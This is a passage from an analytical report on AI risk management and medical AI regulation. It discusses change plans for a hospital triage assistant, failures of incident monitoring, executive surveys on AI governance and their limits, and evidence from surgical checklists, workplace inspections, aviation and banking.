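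The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in its first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how much detail the provider must give. A provider could try to describe its next model as "improved language understanding", which would cover almost any change.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as a discussion paper and not a policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating standard tests, having clinicians review samples of a device's answers, and watching for falling performance. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the FDA has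 in practice been reluctant to do this.

In the audit calculation, clinicians reviewing random samples would probably miss a rise from one to five misplaced emergencies a month, but repeating a test on known emergencies would probably detect it. The methods are therefore not interchangeable. If regulators let companies do less testing before release, they should say how large a decline later monitoring must detect, and how quickly.

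The discussion paper also covers device makers that build on another company's model. The model's developer could file information about it with the FDA, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would still have to prove their own products safe and effective. This division of responsibility is right because a developer that tests a model's general medical knowledge may know nothing about how the model sorts one hospital's messages.

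The hospital group can write its own change plan even if no regulator requires one. It can decide which tests every version must pass and which changes need a new decision, although it cannot predict how the next model will differ.

| Change | Before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a known fault | Rerun the test set, including messages that showed the fault |
| The vendor replaces the language model | Rerun the test set, then run the new model in the background for a month |
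| The hospital changes the assistant's instructions | Get the safety team's approval and rerun the test set |
| The assistant starts answering patients | Assess the risks again and ask the board for approval |

This plan works only if the contract lets the group keep the old version during the tests. Otherwise, the group must be ready to sort messages by hand for a month or accept an update it has not fully tested.

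### How monitoring fails

Some organisations start measuring only after they suspect a problem. By then they may have no baseline, because the old version is gone and nobody recorded how well staff worked without AI. The hospital group had compared its nurses' sorting with admission records, so it could tell that five misses a month was about the same as the nurses' own rate of 60 a year. Without that comparison, it might have mistaken the figure for a disaster or an improvement.

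Alerts are useful only if someone is responsible for responding to them. A warning sent to a shared mailbox might go unread because the safety team and IT each assume the other is checking it. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* recommends that institutions define who reviews alerts, how quickly they must respond, and how they will escalate a problem. An institution could name one person and a deputy for each shift, and send alerts to nurses if neither responds within an hour.

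Near misses often go unrecorded because the person who catches one has already solved the immediate problem. For example, a nurse who finds an emergency in the routine queue might phone the patient and carry on without reporting it. At the higher miss rate of 0.5%, nurses would catch about 40 emergencies for every patient who suffered lasting harm, so a hospital that recorded only injuries would miss those 40 warnings. A button marked "wrong queue" would make recording easy, but nurses will stop pressing it if managers use the count to judge how fast they work.

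Even a well-recorded incident may change nothing, as the repeated failure of Waymo's hotline showed. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. The hospital's review could likewise end with a reminder to nurses to read more carefully, which nobody can check. A better review would require a specific change, such as blocking untested updates, with a person responsible and a deadline. Someone outside the team should then test the block by trying to install an untested update.

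## What surveys and studies show about company practice

The methods described so far protect people only where companies use them. Most figures on how many companies use them come from surveys of executives by consultancies, technology companies and other firms that also sell related services. Academic researchers have done smaller studies of company practice, and researchers in a few older industries have tested whether safety procedures reduce harm.

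### What executives reported in 2026

In September 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) concluded from a survey of 202 senior AI executives at large US public companies that companies' controls were not keeping pace with their use of AI. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% of the companies had a formal AI policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems, and 36% had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects. Among companies that put deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed some of their decisions.

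The true share of companies that cannot detect unauthorised agents may be higher than 26%, because a company that misses some may believe it finds them all.

EY also found that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster, as Gonzalez reported in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (2026). That could include both a company that skipped a form for a newsletter tool and one that let an untested agent pay refunds. In March, EY (2026) had reported that 52% of department-level AI projects at technology companies were running without formal approval or oversight.

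For a larger survey that IBM (2026) published in October, the polling company Censuswide questioned more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Eighty percent said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those, 40% said their organisation had changed its AI policy or framework in response, or 32% of all respondents. The low figure is not necessarily a bad sign, because some incidents call for a technical fix more than a new policy. For example, if an agent deletes a file because its access token was too broad, the company mainly needs to narrow the token.

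More worryingly, IBM's respondents did not agree on who would answer for harm done by an AI agent, although 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. More than half admitted gaps in how they oversee AI from vendors and partners. Only 21% continuously monitored the risk from that AI, and 13% required independent assurance or certification.

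IBM also surveyed 2,000 technology executives in the first quarter of the year, and 70% said teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track (CIO Dive, 2026). Their companies' AI inventories were therefore probably incomplete.

In October, BSI found that three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year and that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents (Mills, 2026, *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*). Company risk teams in a Risk.net benchmarking study were still only testing most of their uses of AI (Ye, 2026, *Risk managers go softly-softly on AI adoption*). The people whose job is to challenge AI deployments may therefore have little experience with the technology.

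### Why the figures cannot be combined

The surveys counted different events. In December, EY (2026) released another survey, conducted with the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, of 1,754 business and government leaders. Of these, 99% reported at least one failure or near miss. In a survey described in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* (Gaetano, 2026), 26% of executives said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company.

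| What respondents reported | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A problem or near miss with an AI agent that someone had to deal with | 1,754 business and government leaders | 99% |
| An AI-related incident that reached the board or top executives | More than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East | 80% |
| An AI failure | Businesses in BSI's study | 75% |
| An AI incident with material negative effects | 202 decision-makers at large US public companies | 36% |
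| An AI error, found by internal audit, that reached the board or outsiders | Executives | 26% |

Suppose the hospital group's refund agent pays 60 patients twice, and a clerk recovers the money the same day. An executive would report this error in EY's December survey, because someone had to step in. They would report it in IBM's survey only if the clerk's manager had told the board or top management. The error would not count in EY's September survey, because it did no material damage. It would not count in Gaetano's survey either, because a clerk, not an auditor, found it.

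A high figure can be a good sign, because an incident reaches the board only if staff notice it and someone passes it on. Some of the 80% in IBM's survey may have better reporting than the other 20%. A hospital whose nurses had stopped pressing the "wrong queue" button would truthfully answer that no incident had reached its board, even if errors continued.

Many of these incidents never become public. In IBM's sample, more than 2,500 organisations (80 percent) had at least one incident in a year. Tang and colleagues' data show that the public database AIAAIC recently grew by only about 1,000 incidents a year worldwide. Many of the missing incidents were probably minor, but nobody outside the companies can tell how many.

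Small changes of wording also affect how confident companies appear. Deloitte (2026) asked 200 finance chiefs at large North American organisations how much confidence they had in their AI governance, and reported that 43% felt confident and 53.5% "only somewhat confident". *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026), Deloitte's press release about the same survey, combined the two groups and reported that 96% were "somewhat or very confident". Grant Thornton (2026) reported that 78% of nearly 1,000 US business leaders lacked "full confidence" that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, but that group could include leaders who were fairly confident of passing.

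The samples differ too. EY's September respondents work for large public companies, whose lawyers and auditors expect written policies. The insurance broker Gallagher surveyed more than 1,200 businesses worldwide and found that 43% had no formal framework for managing AI risk, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026).

Most of the sponsors have something to sell. *AI governance has entered its next phase* (Jackson and McLain, 2026) presents the September survey for EY's assurance practice, which sells reviews like the ones that found problems 92% of the time. IBM sells software for governing AI, BSI sells certification, and Gallagher arranges insurance. Their figures may still be accurate, but the sponsors chose the questions and the headlines, and they benefit if readers feel unprepared. Executives, by contrast,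 have a reason to play down their own failures, and even honest ones cannot report what their departments never told them.

### Interviews, filings and public notices

Interview studies are too small to measure how common a practice is, but they help explain why policies fail to change daily work. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted only under outside pressure and rewarded staff for other work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers, who struggled to get attention for possible harms when colleagues rushed to launch products and managers rewarded whatever they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships these workers depended on.

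This fits EY's finding that nearly half the companies had bypassed their own process. A manager who delays a launch misses a visible target, while a patient who avoids a stroke because of the delay does not appear in any report.

Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the US securities regulator for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025). The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the passages were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing. Lawyers write these passages partly to protect the company if investors sue, so a long list of risks is weak evidence that the company is managing them.

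Researchers can check company practice more directly when a law requires companies to publish information. In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited for bias and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Employers that posted nothing may still have complied, because some may not have used such tools, and employers could decide for themselves whether a tool influenced hiring enough to be covered. Neither the researchers nor job applicants could tell whether an employer that posted nothing had broken the law.

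The companies that build the most advanced models also publish documents with little detail. Stelling and colleagues gave these companies' safety frameworks a median score of 18%.

### An early test of outside assurance

Outside reviewers could find out what a company really does. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure for such reviews and tried it on two working systems. One labels business documents at a large private company, and the other helps a government agency allocate housing assistance.

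The idea for this review comes from accounting, where, according to the paper, an audit checks whether a company's statements are accurate and assurance also examines how the company produced them. The reviewer starts with a table of who should be responsible for what at each stage of a system's life. The reviewer then interviews those people, from senior managers to users, and rates the system against a list of good practices, using evidence such as data and test results. Finally, the reviewer writes a report with recommendations.

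At the hospital group, a reviewer might ask both the manager and the nurses how quickly nurses read the routine queue, then compare their answers with the message logs. A reviewer who read only the written policy would not learn that some messages wait until morning.

Kim and colleagues found problems specific to each system. Six people with experience in assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views on the procedure in interviews. The researchers describe the results as early evidence that the procedure is sound and usable. But they ran both trials themselves, so the trials cannot show whether another team would find the same problems. They also did not test whether a better process leads to a better system, which they say would take long studies across several fields.

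EY's 92% figure is similar evidence from more companies, though with less detail. Reviewers who look for problems usually find some, but the figure does not show how serious the problems were or whether the companies fixed them.

### Comparing companies with and without controls

In EY's December survey, only 6% of organisations, or about 105 of the 1,754, could monitor most or all of their AI agents, detect problems and recover from them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Among organisations that had seen an agent take a wrong action, 77% of those with all these controls said they had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others.

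If most of the 105 had seen a wrong action, the 15-point gap is unlikely to be luck, but this does not show that the controls caused it. Organisations with full controls may also have more money, better engineers or easier tasks for their agents. The same person usually described both the controls and the results, and someone who believes the controls are complete will tend to believe they work. On the other hand, organisations with poor monitoring may have missed some of the wrong actions that took effect, which would make their 62% too high and the measured gap too small.

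The organisations with full controls were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54%, compared with 33% of the others). This extra freedom could cancel out the benefit of better controls. Suppose the hospital's refund agent makes 1,000 payments a month, ten of them wrong, and the controls catch eight of those ten. Better controls might catch nine in ten. But if the hospital then lets the agent make 3,000 payments a month with the same error rate, 30 will be wrong and three will get through, one more than before.

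A year earlier, EY (2025) surveyed 975 executives and reported that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees saw gains in revenue and cost savings. This is also an association, and it concerns company finances, which can improve while customers come to more harm.

None of these studies measured harm to people before and after a company began managing AI risks. The best evidence that risk management procedures can work comes from older fields.

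### Tests in surgery, workplaces, aviation and banking

Surgical checklists have had some of the most thorough testing. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics before the first cut and counting the sponges afterwards. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), by Alex Haynes and colleagues, compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist. Among nearly 7,700 patients, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%.

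Ontario then told all its hospitals to use checklists. David Urbach and colleagues' *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) covered more than 200,000 operations at 101 of them. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and complications barely changed. In a study published in 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in a random order, so that departments still waiting could serve as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

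The results probably differ in part because hospitals can adopt a checklist without really using it. Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital for *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012). According to the hospital's records, staff completed the checklist before every operation, but the researchers saw them carry out an average of four of the 13 checks.

Strong evidence also supports outside inspections. California's workplace safety agency chooses some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen, and found that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%. Because the agency chose at random, the inspected firms were unlikely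 to have been more careful to begin with.

The evidence that error reporting made aviation safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. Flying became much safer after US pilots began reporting errors to NASA in 1976, but the system opened to all airlines at once, so nobody could compare airlines with and without it. Other safeguards arrived at about the same time. After the 1974 crash that prompted the reporting system, the regulator required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground.

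The closest evidence from banks is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), by Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli. It scored US banks on the standing of their risk managers, using signs such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. Cautious banks may simply hire stronger risk managers, so this does not prove that the managers caused the difference.

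Formal approval of models has a poorer record. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German banks that used their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. They found that the banks systematically understated the risk of their loans, even though supervisors had to approve the models, and that banks with more to gain understated it more.

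### What carries over to AI

A surgical checklist reminds staff to take steps that doctors already know prevent harm. Checklists should also work for familiar AI risks, by reminding staff to keep a separate backup or remove broad access tokens. But surgical checklists give little reason to think that a checklist will protect patients from a failure nobody has imagined. The inspections in California also concerned mostly familiar hazards, such as unguarded saws, which inspectors know how to recognize.

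A trial of AI safeguards would be harder because serious harms are rarer than surgical complications. The hospital group would see only about one lasting injury every 50 months, or 0.24 a year. If a new safeguard halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 200 hospital groups with the safeguard and 200 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck.

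If the researchers counted misplaced emergencies instead of injuries, they could detect a fall from 12 a year to six with about four hospital groups on each side of the comparison, provided the groups were otherwise similar. They would need a reliable way to find the misplaced messages, such as tracing emergency admissions back to them. They would also have to assume that fewer misplaced messages mean fewer injuries, which is reasonable here but less so for a measure such as the number of staff who have read the AI policy.

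The vendor in the example could run such a trial with little extra work. It has 200 customers and will probably introduce any new safeguard in stages, so it could choose the order at random, as the Norwegian researchers did. It could then compare the customers who have the safeguard with those still waiting for it.

Trials of this kind are already possible for single safeguards. One example is the trial of reminders and traffic lights for physicians using ChatGPT, although it measured answers to test cases rather than patients' health. An entire risk management programme is harder to test because companies adopt many practices together and usually choose when to start.

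The results from California and the banks suggest that it matters who does the checking. California's inspectors did not depend on the firms they inspected, and the successful banks gave their risk managers high standing. This supports giving a hospital's safety team the power to stop the assistant. It also suggests that the low share requiring independent assurance or certification, 13% according to IBM, is a weakness, though no AI study has yet shown how much harm such assurance prevents.

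### Paperwork or an early stage

The gap between policy and practice may mean that much AI risk management is for show. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep them separate from daily work. A company that has an AI policy but cannot detect unauthorised agents fits that description, as does a hospital that ticks off 13 checks but performs only four.

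A more hopeful view is that companies usually write policies before they learn to follow them. Airlines carried passengers for decades before pilots had a safe way to report mistakes. Kim and colleagues expect AI assurance to develop as assurance did in more mature industries, with established standards and trained, independent professionals. Some companies are moving in that direction. In IBM's survey, 41% of executives in the European Union said they were speeding up investment in governance before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027.

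The history of other industries only partly supports this view, because they rarely improved with time alone. Britain required oil companies to write safety cases only after Piper Alpha, and American pilots got their reporting system only after the 1974 crash. By contrast, US bank supervisors removed generative AI from their model guidance in April 2026, which weakened outside pressure on banks in at least one respect. The Ontario hospitals also showed that outside pressure is not always enough.

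Each description is probably true of some companies, but a one-time survey cannot show which. Neely suggests that a company ask when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. An example would show that the reviews are more than paperwork. A company without one may have had only good proposals, but that becomes hard to believe after dozens of reviews.

The European rules could provide a much larger test, because researchers could compare harm before and after the rules take effect in December 2027. But the Act's duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems starts at the same time, so reports will probably rise even if injuries fall. To measure the effect on patients, hospitals would have to start counting misplaced emergencies now.
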